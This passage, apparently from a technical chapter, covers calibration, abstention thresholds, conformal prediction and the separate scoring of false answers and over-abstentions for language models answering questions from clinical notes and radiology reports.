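Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities without changing their order. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tried it on Kimi K2.6, a language model that had to choose among four diagnoses for emergency patients with abdominal disease. The Brier score of its confidence improved from 0.219 to 0.124, but the AUROC stayed at 0.686. To improve the ranking, they trained the model to predict how often it would succeed with different parts of a patient's record, which raised the AUROC to 0.844.

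### Overconfidence on unfamiliar text

The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracy on different kinds of text. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT on the original SQuAD and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which included news articles, trivia and web search results. Every question had an answer in its text. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

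The simplest measure of confidence was the probability of the model's best span. The alternative was a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its seven inputs were the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, which was never the one used in the test.

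| Confidence measure | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best span | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The raw probabilities did badly because they were too high on unfamiliar text. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore accepted too many wrong answers from unfamiliar text and rejected good answers from familiar text. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage. A hospital system trained on discharge summaries would face the same problem if clinicians also used it on nursing notes.

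Using the extra data for the calibrator gave 56.1% coverage at 80% accuracy, compared with 51.8% when the data was added to the model's own training instead. Passage length was a useful input to the calibrator, perhaps because it helps to identify the kind of text. Without it, the calibrator's coverage fell to 51.7%.

Some apparent mistakes in the ranking were faults in the data. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident errors on trivia questions and found that 62 were acceptable answers, either valid alternatives or slightly different spans. They also read 100 questions that the system had declined but would have answered correctly, according to the dataset. In a quarter of these, the paragraph did not contain enough evidence to answer the question.

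### Why confidence misses unanswerable questions

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether the same confidence scores could identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They chose the threshold that gave the most exact matches, counting an abstention as a match when the question was unanswerable. The calibrator scored 54.0 and the raw probability scored 53.1, both only slightly better than the 48.9 from always abstaining.

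Training on unanswerable questions didn't help with selective prediction. Switching the training data from the original SQuAD to SQuAD 2.0 barely changed the area under the calibrator's risk-coverage curve, which went from 18.47 to 18.38 (lower is better). With raw probabilities, the area got slightly worse, rising from 20.54 to 20.81.

In selective prediction, a system should abstain when its own answer is likely to be wrong, even if a better model could answer. On an unanswerable question, it should abstain because no reader could find the answer in the text. Unfamiliar text often lowers a model's confidence, though not by enough. But the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are about familiar paragraphs and resemble questions the model has learned to answer, so they don't look unusual.

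The way a span extractor calculates probabilities makes this worse. A model trained only on answerable questions divides all its probability among the spans in the text. If the question is what the woman's white cell count was when she went home, the model may give nearly all the probability to "15.2" because every other span in the note scores much lower.

Thresholds work much better for unanswerable questions when applied to BERT's null score, which the model learns from unanswerable examples. The failure here came from using confidence in an answer as a substitute for judging whether the text contains one.

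### Tests on newer models

Later models have the same weakness. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, comparing confidence in the answer, based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote, with a probe of the model's internal activity before it answered. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

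| Signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable | Sound or false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words in the question alone | not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but detected unanswerable questions poorly. The probe's near-perfect score in the middle column is less impressive given that a classifier using only the words of the question scored 0.87. The last column is a fairer test because both kinds of question came from the same Reddit forum.

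When told to look for false premises, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of sound premises. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the probe flagged, the model objected to 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones.

None of Wagner's questions came with a text, so the results apply only indirectly to extractive question answering. Zhang and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0 and a different probability. They told two models to give a fixed reply if the passage had no answer, then measured how likely each model was to give that reply. After calibration, this probability alone had Brier scores of 0.097 and 0.119 on a set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, where always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Using it to veto answers raised Gemma's F1 from 70.7 to 78.1 but hardly changed Qwen's.

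A model's output can help show whether a question is answerable if the developer reads the probability of abstaining instead of the probability of the answer. But even a model asked directly whether the evidence is sufficient can be wrong when it is almost sufficient. Li and colleagues used questions that require three facts in sequence and asked a model whether it had enough information to answer. When the model had only the first two facts, its average confidence that it could answer was 0.71, but it succeeded just 6% of the time. Their training lowered that confidence to 0.16.

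Combining two signals often works better than using either alone. Joren and colleagues gave a simple classifier both a model's self-rated confidence and a separate judgment of whether the context was sufficient. At some levels of coverage, accuracy rose by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B on one dataset. On a harder dataset, where the model was right only 18% of the time, adding the judgment did not help.

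### Deriving the threshold from costs

Once a system has a calibrated probability *p* that a question is unanswerable, the best threshold follows from the penalty *f* for a false answer and the penalty *r* for an over-abstention. We assume for now that the system always finds the right span when there is one.

If the system answers, its expected cost is *pf*, because it makes an error only when the question is unanswerable. If it abstains, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*r*. It should therefore answer when

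pf < (1 − p)r

which is the same as

p < r / (r + f)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false answer is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. If a question has a 30% chance of being unanswerable, then with *f* = 4 and *r* = 1, answering has an expected loss of 1.2 and abstaining 0.7, so the system should abstain even though the text probably contains the answer.

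The threshold depends only on the ratio of *f* to *r*, so a developer doesn't need to estimate either one separately. The developer can ask clinicians how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one false answer. If they say four, *f* is four times *r*. BERT's scores are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so if those probabilities are calibrated, the model should answer when its best answer's score exceeds the null score by about ln(*f*/*r*), or 1.4 in this example.

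In practice a system sometimes picks the wrong span. Let *q* be the chance that its span is right if the text has an answer, and suppose that a wrong span costs as much as a false answer. The condition for answering becomes

pf + (1 − p)(1 − q)f < (1 − p)r

With *f* = 4*r* and *q* = 0.9, the cut-off falls from 0.2 to 0.13. At *q* = 0.75 it reaches zero, so the system should not answer even if the text certainly contains the answer. A model that often extracts the wrong words therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one set from its answerability score alone.

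### The costs implied by common tuning rules

Developers who tune a threshold for the best SQuAD score are also choosing how heavily to weight false answers against over-abstentions, usually without saying so. A false answer loses the 1 point the model would have earned by abstaining, and an over-abstention loses *s* points, where *s* is the average score of the model's spans on answerable questions. To maximize the expected score, the model should therefore abstain when the probability that the question is unanswerable is above *s*/(*s* + 1).

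For a model whose spans average 0.8, the cut-off is 0.44, which implies that a false answer is only 1.25 times as bad as abstaining on an answerable question. A hospital that considers a false answer four times as bad would want a cut-off of 0.2 or lower.

Another common rule implies a less obvious ratio of *f* to *r*. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* uses the threshold that minimizes the sum of the squares of the two error rates. If the two rates are equal at that threshold, a small change in it trades one percentage point of false answers for one point of over-abstention. In a set of 400 questions of which 100 are unanswerable, that means preventing one false answer for every three needless refusals added, so the rule implies that *f* is three times *r*. If half the questions were unanswerable, it would imply that *f* and *r* are equal.

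A developer can instead set a maximum rate of false answers. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds that allowed answers to at most 5% or 10% of the unanswerable questions in a tuning set. Such thresholds had rejected many correct answers in earlier experiments, so the main results use thresholds tuned for F1.

### When the share of unanswerable questions changes

A calibrated probability that a question is unanswerable depends on how common such questions were in the data used to train or calibrate the model. If they become rarer, the same evidence should produce a lower probability. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is simplest in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*.

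new odds = old odds × (odds for the new share) / (odds for the old share)

Suppose half the questions in the original data were unanswerable, and the model gives a new question a 0.5 probability of being unanswerable. The odds are 1 in both cases. If only a quarter of the questions in the hospital are unanswerable, as in Sinha and McDonald's radiology test set, the odds for the new share are 0.25/0.75, or one third. The question's adjusted odds are then also one third, which is a probability of 0.25.

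Without the correction, the system declines too often. With a cut-off of 0.2, it should answer when the corrected odds are below 0.25, which in this example corresponds to an original probability below 0.43. If the 0.2 cut-off were applied to the uncorrected probabilities, the system would decline every question between 0.2 and 0.43, although answering them has the lower expected loss. If unanswerable questions become more common instead, the uncorrected system gives too many false answers.

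To find the new share, someone has to label a random sample of the questions clinicians actually ask. If 50 of 200 are unanswerable, the true share is probably between 19% and 31%. The cut-off on the original probabilities could then be from about 0.36 to 0.52, so the sample is enough to show that 0.2 is much too strict but not to determine the exact value.

The correction assumes that only the share of unanswerable questions has changed. It won't work if the questions also differ in kind, for example if the original data contained near misses written by crowdworkers and the hospital's questions are about things the record never mentions. In that case the developer needs labeled examples from the hospital to recalibrate the scores.

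An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that recalibration can matter a lot. They trained probes to recognize whether a short scenario contained the evidence needed to answer a question, then tested them on new scenarios. The probes nearly always scored the version of a scenario with the evidence above the version with an irrelevant sentence. Yet with the original thresholds, average accuracy over the two classes was only 64% for Qwen and 59% for Gemma. Resetting the thresholds on other new scenarios raised it to 90% and 92%. The scenarios came from reused templates, so the gains may be smaller on real notes.

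### Fixing an error rate with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method of choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a set limit, without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. For example, a developer could use it to limit false answers to 10%.

1. Collect 99 questions that clinicians have confirmed are unanswerable and that resemble those the system will receive.
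2. Run the system on each one and record its score in favor of answering.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold.
4. Answer a new question only if its score is above the threshold.

If a new unanswerable question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false answer is at most 10%. For *n* questions and a limit of α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

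This version uses only unanswerable questions, so its limit still holds if their share changes. The limit does not hold if some of the original 99 questions are mislabeled, or if new unanswerable questions are of a different kind, because a new question is then not equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 questions the developer might have collected. With any one set, the long-run false-answer rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%, though a larger set narrows this range. The guarantee does not limit over-abstention either, so a system with useless scores could meet it by declining about 90% of all questions.

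Wagner used a stricter method that tests the threshold on a separate set of questions and calculates an upper limit for each error rate. The aim was for the model to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the answerable questions it would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, separate thresholds for answerability and confidence met both limits and kept 12 of 16 correct answers in the final test, while a single confidence threshold kept 5. Combining the two signals into one score kept 13, but it does not show which signal caused each refusal.

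The limits were hard to meet because these tests were small. For one model, a single false answer among 28 unanswerable questions put the upper limit at 16%, which was slightly too high. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, Llama-3.1-8B met both limits 68 times and the smallest model only 18 times.

For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction usually produces a set of options that should include the right one at least 90% of the time, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to study abstention in medical question answering.

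### Differences between specialties and question types

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A system that gives false answers to 10% of all unanswerable questions might do so for 5% of those about drugs and 20% of those about procedures.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the quality of uncertainty estimates in clinical question answering varies in this way. They tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice exam questions from 11 specialties and sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and procedure. Their main measure of uncertainty was semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times, and the more its answers disagree, the higher the entropy.

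No model was best throughout. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest accuracy, about 89%, but was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which was right about 85% of the time. On questions about procedures, a 70-billion-parameter biomedical model had the highest accuracy, but its confidence had the worst calibration and AUROC. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best overall at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but it was among the worst calibrated and got only about half the questions right in most of the common specialties.

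Some of the variation between specialties could be chance. GPT-4.1, which Testoni and Calixto tested separately, had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in neurology. But each specialty had only 145 questions, and the model got about 15 wrong in cardiology and 18 in neurology, so neither figure is precise.

The method of measuring confidence also made a large difference. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the average probability of the words in the answer had an AUROC of 0.66, while semantic entropy reached 0.84 but took ten times as much computation. A method that needed less computation than semantic entropy reached 0.79 by using the length of the model's written reasoning, the number of questions in it and how often the word "Wait" appeared.

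The conformal prediction sets were supposed to contain the right option 90% of the time, but for Llama-3.1-70B they did so only 85.5% of the time. With 870 test questions, that shortfall is too large to be chance, so the questions used to set the threshold probably differed from the test questions in some way. For the biomedical model, the sets contained the right option 90.1% of the time overall, with 92.4% in cardiology and 86.2% in infectious diseases. Each of these two groups had only 145 questions, so the gap between them could be chance. Even a real gap would be consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average.

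Every question in the study had a right answer among its options, so the results cover wrong answers but not unanswerable questions. Answerability scores probably vary in the same way, because notes from different departments differ in length, vocabulary and how often they include a reason. A hospital can check this by calculating both error rates for each department and question type before choosing a single threshold.

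Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough labeled questions in that group. With the method above and a 10% limit, the minimum is nine unanswerable questions per group. With only nine, the threshold would be the highest of their scores, so one unusual question could make the system decline to answer almost every question in that group.

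## Scoring false answers and over-abstention separately

To choose a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is, a developer has to know how often the system makes each kind. Many published results omit those rates and give only a single F1 score, calculated by the SQuAD 2.0 rule, which combines the decision to answer with the quality of the answers.

### The SQuAD 2.0 scoring rule

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any span scores 0. On an answerable one, abstaining scores 0 and a span scores between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the reference answer.

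The measure of shared words is itself called F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of the returned words that belong to the reference answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference answer's words that the system returned. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer to "Why did the doctors stop lisinopril?" is "low blood pressure", and the system returns "because of low blood pressure". Three of its five words are in the reference, so *P* is 0.6, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.75. The same answer scores 0 on exact match, a stricter measure. If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts.

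The overall F1 is the average over all questions. With *A* answerable and *U* unanswerable questions, it works out as

overall F1 = [A × (1 − over-abstention rate) × span F1 + U × (1 − false-answer rate)] / (A + U)

where span F1 is the average score on the answerable questions that the system answered. Three quantities go into one figure, so a system can make up for many false answers by declining less often or by choosing better spans.

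The standard software partly separates the two errors. Hugging Face's *squad v2*, a version of the scoring program, also reports separate F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. But the score on answerable questions still combines over-abstention with span quality.

*RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a dataset of questions about radiology reports, includes an extreme case of over-abstention. A BERT model trained only on emrQA had an F1 of 25.08 on one set of radiology questions and 35.21 on another, and its exact-match score equaled its F1 on each set. An abstention gets the same score, 0 or 1, on both metrics, so a model that always abstains has identical F1 and exact-match scores. This model abstained on almost every question.

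That is odd, because every question in emrQA has an answer. Soni and colleagues don't explain it, but empty training windows are a likely cause, as with the Mayo Clinic system.

### Two models with almost the same F1

In October 2026 Sinha and McDonald tested 13 language models on the RadQA test set, which has 614 questions about 104 reports. They prompted each model to give the shortest exact span that answered the question and to flag whether the report answered it. The newest model was Claude Opus 5, released that July.

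With no examples in the prompt, 11 of the 13 models had F1 scores between 0.669 and 0.738. Their false-answer rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%. The table converts the rates of five models into counts.

| Model | F1 | False answers, out of 154 | Over-abstentions, out of 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 19 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 18 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 25 | 26 |
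| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 35 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 40 | 60 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Maverick are the clearest example of two models with nearly the same F1 but different errors. Sonnet earned 136 points for correct abstentions and about 304 for its spans, for a total of 440 out of 614. Maverick earned 119 and about 317, for a total of 436. However, Maverick gave almost twice as many false answers as Sonnet, and Sonnet declined more than twice as many answerable questions as Maverick. The difference in false answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

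Sonnet gave 17 fewer false answers than Maverick but declined 31 more answerable questions, so which model is better depends on how bad a false answer is relative to an over-abstention. If span quality is ignored, the two are equally good when one false answer is as bad as 31/17, or about 1.8, over-abstentions. Sonnet is better above that ratio and Maverick is better below it.

The break-even ratio also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable, which is a quarter here. If the share were one in ten and each model's error rates stayed the same, Sonnet would have fewer chances to avoid a false answer and more chances to decline needlessly, so the ratio would rise to about 5.5.

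The ratio built into F1 is only about 1.3 for these two models, so Maverick would have scored higher if only the decisions to answer or abstain had counted. Sonnet has the higher F1 because its answer spans were slightly better, averaging 0.76 against Maverick's 0.73.

Opus 5 complicates the choice. It gave ten fewer false answers than Maverick and made two fewer over-abstentions, so it is better at any ratio, although their F1 scores differ by only 0.004. Compared with Sonnet, it gave 7 more false answers but declined 33 fewer answerable questions, for a break-even ratio of 4.7. A hospital that considers a false answer four times as bad as an over-abstention should prefer Opus 5 to Sonnet, even though Sonnet has the lowest false-answer rate of all. (The gap of 7 could be chance.)

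Other kinds of test have the same problem. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled the answer options of several questions about a passage and deleted some of the right ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed by 0.003 in accuracy on the questions that still had answers. On the questions that no longer had one, Flash gave a false answer 28% of the time and Flash-Lite 70%. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark about Arctic science, the model with the highest accuracy declined to answer 63% of the questions that had a valid option.

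Among the 13 radiology models, those that picked better spans did not clearly give fewer false answers. F1 and the false-answer rate had a correlation of −0.59, but part of that is automatic because F1 rewards correct abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald calculated F1 from the answerable questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. They also found that a model that did well on a report's answerable questions did not give fewer false answers about the same report, though with about four answerable questions per report, they could have missed a modest effect.

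### Splitting a change in F1

The same ambiguity arises when F1 changes after a developer edits a prompt. The model may be choosing different spans, or it may be abstaining on different questions. Sinha and McDonald separate the two by comparing each question's score before and after the edit.

Let *d* be the change in a question's score, *n* the number of questions, and *E* the set of answerable questions that the model answered both times. The change in F1 is then

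ΔF1 = (1/n) × (sum of d over questions in E) + (1/n) × (sum of d over all other questions)

The first term, the extraction part, reflects only changes in the spans. The second, the answerability part, covers new abstentions, questions the model declined before but now answers, and any change of decision on an unanswerable question.

Here is an invented example with four questions about the hospital note.

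| Question | Before | Score | After | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the doctors stop lisinopril? | because of low blood pressure | 0.75 | low blood pressure | 1 | +0.25 |
| What did the X-ray show? | lower lobe pneumonia | 0.86 | abstains | 0 | −0.86 |
| What was her white cell count when she went home? | 15.2 | 0 | abstains | 1 | +1 |
| Does she smoke? | abstains | 1 | abstains | 1 | 0 |

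F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Only the lisinopril question belongs to *E*, so extraction contributes 0.25/4, or about 0.06, to the increase. Answerability contributes (−0.86 + 1 + 0)/4, or about 0.04. F1 on the answerable questions alone is misleading because it falls from 0.80 to 0.50 even though the only span that changed got better.

A companion test measures the quality of the answers that the new abstentions removed, because declining a question does little harm if the model would have returned a poor span. For the answerable questions that the model newly declined, the test compares the average score of its earlier answers with the average score on the questions it still answers. If the withdrawn answers scored clearly lower, the model has become usefully selective. If they scored about the same, it is discarding good answers.

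### Adding one unanswerable example to the prompt

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt because it is easy and needs no training. Sinha and McDonald added three, one at a time. The first had its answer in the Findings section of a report, where the radiologist describes the image in detail. The second had its answer in the Impression, which summarizes the findings. The third was the near miss about gallbladder stones, marked unanswerable. The figures are averages over the 13 models.

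| Examples in the prompt | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Findings | 0.698 | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Findings and Impression | 0.706 | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Findings, Impression and unanswerable | 0.693 | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The F1 is about the same in the top and bottom rows, but with the examples the models together gave 63 fewer false answers and declined 154 more answerable questions.

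Most of that shift came with the unanswerable example. It lowered F1 by 0.0126, with the answerability part falling by 0.0127 and the extraction part rising by 0.0001. The spans were as good as before, but 12 of the 13 models abstained on answerable questions more often.

The models withdrew 272 answers that they had given with the previous prompt. The withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the answers they kept, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the withdrawn answers, 207 (about three-quarters) had an F1 of at least 0.5. With no examples in the prompt, about 83% of all answers to answerable questions scored that high, so the models were not much better than random at choosing which answers to withdraw.

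In return, 73 false answers disappeared, but 18 new ones appeared, for a net reduction of 55. The ratio of losses to gains depends on what one counts.

| Method of counting | Lost | False answers avoided | Lost per false answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers withdrawn, false answers removed | 207 | 73 | 2.8 |
| Good answers withdrawn, net fall in false answers | 207 | 55 | 3.8 |
| Net rise in over-abstentions, net fall in false answers | 222 | 55 | 4.0 |

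Sinha and McDonald give the gross figure, about three good answers lost for each false answer removed. The bottom row gives the net figure, which subtracts the 18 new false answers and the 50 answerable questions that models had declined before and now answered. This row is the fairest for choosing between prompts because it treats both errors alike. By that count, a hospital that considers a false answer four times as bad as an over-abstention would have roughly broken even.

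One unusual model, LLaMA 4 Scout, also skews the average, accounting for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers. The two answerable examples had raised its false answers from 40 to 53, and the unanswerable one cut them to 19. The other 12 models together gave only 21 fewer false answers, with four of them giving more, and made 159 more over-abstentions, a ratio of nearly eight additional over-abstentions to each false answer in the net reduction.

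There was only one unanswerable example, and it always came third, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of any third example. The explanation given for it was only that the report did not mention the information. Explaining why the stone in the bile duct was a trap might have taught the models to recognize similar ones.

Other results suggest that the trade-off between false answers and over-abstention varies a lot. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5 five examples each, including one unanswerable question, and tested the models on a general benchmark.

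| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | With examples | Over-abstention rate | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 59.2% | 18.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 45.9% | 12.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% | 66.2% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

The smallest model, which had almost never abstained when it should, improved by 50 points and over-abstained only 4 points more. The middle one hardly changed. An example that works for one model may not work for another, even in the same family.

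The effect of the answerable examples is harder to interpret. They raised word-overlap F1 by 0.0136, and 64% of that gain came from answerability. Sinha and McDonald also used RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical entities and relations in two spans instead of their words. It rose by 0.0235, and 73% of that gain came from extraction. Without radiologists to judge the spans, there is no way to tell which measure is closer to the truth. For the unanswerable example, almost all of the change came from answerability under both measures.

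### Keeping an answer only if other models also answer

Since the examples mostly changed the decision to answer, Sinha and McDonald tried to improve that decision directly. Their consensus gate counts how many of the other 12 models answer the question. If the count reaches a threshold, the system keeps its own span; otherwise it abstains. The gate never overrides an abstention, so it can only reduce false answers and add over-abstentions.

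They chose the threshold on half of the reports, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. With no examples in the prompt, the false-answer rate fell by 4.0 points on average and the over-abstention rate rose by 1.0. Over the full test set, each model would give about six fewer false answers and abstain wrongly about five more times. That is less than one added over-abstention per false answer avoided, far better than the four added by the unanswerable example. F1 rose by 0.005, which could be chance.

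Each question requires 13 model calls, and most of the benefit went to the models that had the highest false-answer rates. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell by 14.4 points to about 11.6%, close to the 11.7% that Sonnet 4.5 already had with a single call. Apart from the four models that gained most, the average fall was only about 1.5 points. Asking one other model instead of 12 takes far fewer calls, but it lowered F1 by 0.013.

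A gate can remove only the false answers that enough other models do not give, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so gates could become less useful as models improve.

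*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of voting models with other groups of equal ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on each of the ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones.

### The gap to a fine-tuned system and to people

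None of the 13 models matched RadQA-DPO, a system that Al Nahian and Kavuluru built in 2025 by fine-tuning a language model with only 3 billion parameters. RadQA-DPO has an F1 of 0.775 and an exact-match score of 0.552. The best of the general models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.748 and 0.482. But the published results for RadQA-DPO include only F1 and exact match, so we can't tell from them whether it gives fewer false answers.

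People did better still on the 280 test questions for which two annotators had marked answers. When Sinha and McDonald scored one annotator against the other, F1 was 0.935 and exact match was 0.746, while the models averaged 0.756 and 0.318 against the same annotators. Some of that gap comes from differences over where a span should begin and end. But the models reached only 73% of the human score on RadGraph F1, which is less sensitive to boundaries, compared with 81% on word-overlap F1, so they were also missing clinical content.

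All 280 questions have answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about who is better at abstaining. For the whole test set, Sinha and McDonald quote annotator scores of 90.3 and 78.7 from Soni and colleagues, and a score of 63.6 for the best BERT model of 2022.

Those figures may belong to a different set of questions. The BERT models trained only on emrQA, which abstained almost every time, scored 25.08 and 24.92 on what Soni and colleagues call the development set. Those percentages are 154 and 153 out of 614, which exactly fits the later study's test set. On what the 2022 paper calls the test set, the same models scored 35.21. The names of the two sets seem to have been swapped. If so, the annotators' scores would change little, to 92.1 and 81.4, but the best BERT model's score would be 69.4, higher than 6 of the 13 language models scored without examples.

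### Limits of the radiology study

All the questions come from one hospital's reports, and the 154 unanswerable ones are spread over just 57 reports, so the false-answer rates are imprecise. Sonnet 4.5's rate could plausibly be from 6% to 18%, and Maverick's from 15% to 32%.

No radiologist reviewed the errors. The study counts an answer as false if the physician annotators had marked the question unanswerable, and some of those labels are probably wrong. If 10 of the 154 questions did have answers in the report, more than half of Sonnet's 18 "false" answers could be correct. The counts also don't distinguish harmless mistakes from ones that could change a patient's treatment.

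Sinha and McDonald set the gate's threshold and tested the gate on reports from the same test set, with the same 13 models. A hospital would therefore have to choose the threshold again on its own reports.

### A reporting checklist

1. **Give both error rates, as counts.** "18 of 154" lets a reader judge the precision and recalculate for a different mix of questions. Define the rates as well, because names vary. In *RefusalBench*, for example, the false-answer rate is the "missed refusal rate" and the over-abstention rate is the "false refusal rate". Confidence intervals should allow for several questions coming from the same report.
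2. **Score the spans separately.** Average over the answerable questions that the system answered. Use exact match if clinicians will see the copied text, and a measure of clinical content if the answers will fill in a form.
3. **Give the score for always abstaining.** A system close to it may be doing little else.
4. **Say how you chose the threshold, and on which questions.** Hugging Face's program also prints the best score that any threshold could have achieved on the questions it is scoring. That figure is too optimistic, since nobody can choose a threshold that way in use.
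5. **Say what counts as abstaining.** A model that writes freely may hedge instead of clearly declining. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system never clearly refused any of ten unanswerable questions, but most of its responses were hedges. It looks careful if a hedge counts as abstaining and reckless if it doesn't. The language model that judged the responses agreed with people about refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, so check any automatic judge by hand.
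6. **Count other refusals and technical failures separately.** A model may decline for reasons unrelated to the text. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model came last of four on a medical exam when refusals counted as errors, and first when they were left out. Give both figures, since a clinician who gets no answer is no better off for knowing that the model could have given one.
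7. **Publish the exact prompt and answer format, and test again after any change.** When Eltahir and colleagues printed "none of these" among the options, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false-answer rate fell from 70% to 24%, while its over-abstention rate rose from 5% to 16%.
8. **When comparing two versions, split the change in F1.** Report how many false answers appeared as well as how many disappeared, do the same for over-abstentions, and give the quality of the answers that the new version withdrew.
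9. **State the cost ratio at which your choice would change.** Ask the clinicians who will use the system for their own ratio before they see which model it favors.
10. **Have clinicians read a sample of each kind of error.** Include false answers, over-abstentions and poorly matched spans, and keep near misses apart from questions about things the text never mentions.

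## Asking clinicians whether the text answers the question

The false-answer and over-abstention rates both depend on the answerability label, which records someone's decision about whether the text answers each question. That label can be wrong. If an annotator mistakenly decides that the hospital note explains why the woman with pneumonia takes metformin, the scoring will count a correct abstention as an error.

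### Who judges, and what they see

Some answerability labels don't need a clinician. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark of questions for hospital databases, used three computer science graduate students to check, for example, whether a question asked for a column that the database lacks. The students agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.88 (kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts).

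Clinical notes need medical readers, but senior physicians don't necessarily label them better. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, five physicians looked for a list of conditions in medical reports, and the senior physicians had lower kappas overall than the residents. The larger problem was that nobody had defined the conditions. Kappa was 0.98 for diabetes but 0.51 for "kidney disease", because some physicians didn't count kidney stones. A sentence of instructions would probably have prevented that disagreement.

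The judges also need to see exactly the text that the system will see, and to mark a question unanswerable if that text doesn't answer it. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) had annotators reread questions that two datasets had labeled "yes" or "no". They found 9% of the questions in one dataset and 13% in the other to be unanswerable. Some came with the wrong passage. Others had a passage that didn't contain the answer. For example, one question asked whether American games work in Australia, but its passage, about Nintendo 64 games, never mentioned Australia. A clinician makes the same mistake by answering "no" to "Does she smoke?" because the note doesn't mention smoking.

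### How physicians labeled RadQA

Soni and colleagues wanted RadQA to contain the questions that physicians have before they read a radiology report. They sampled 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and used all 1,009 of those patients' reports.

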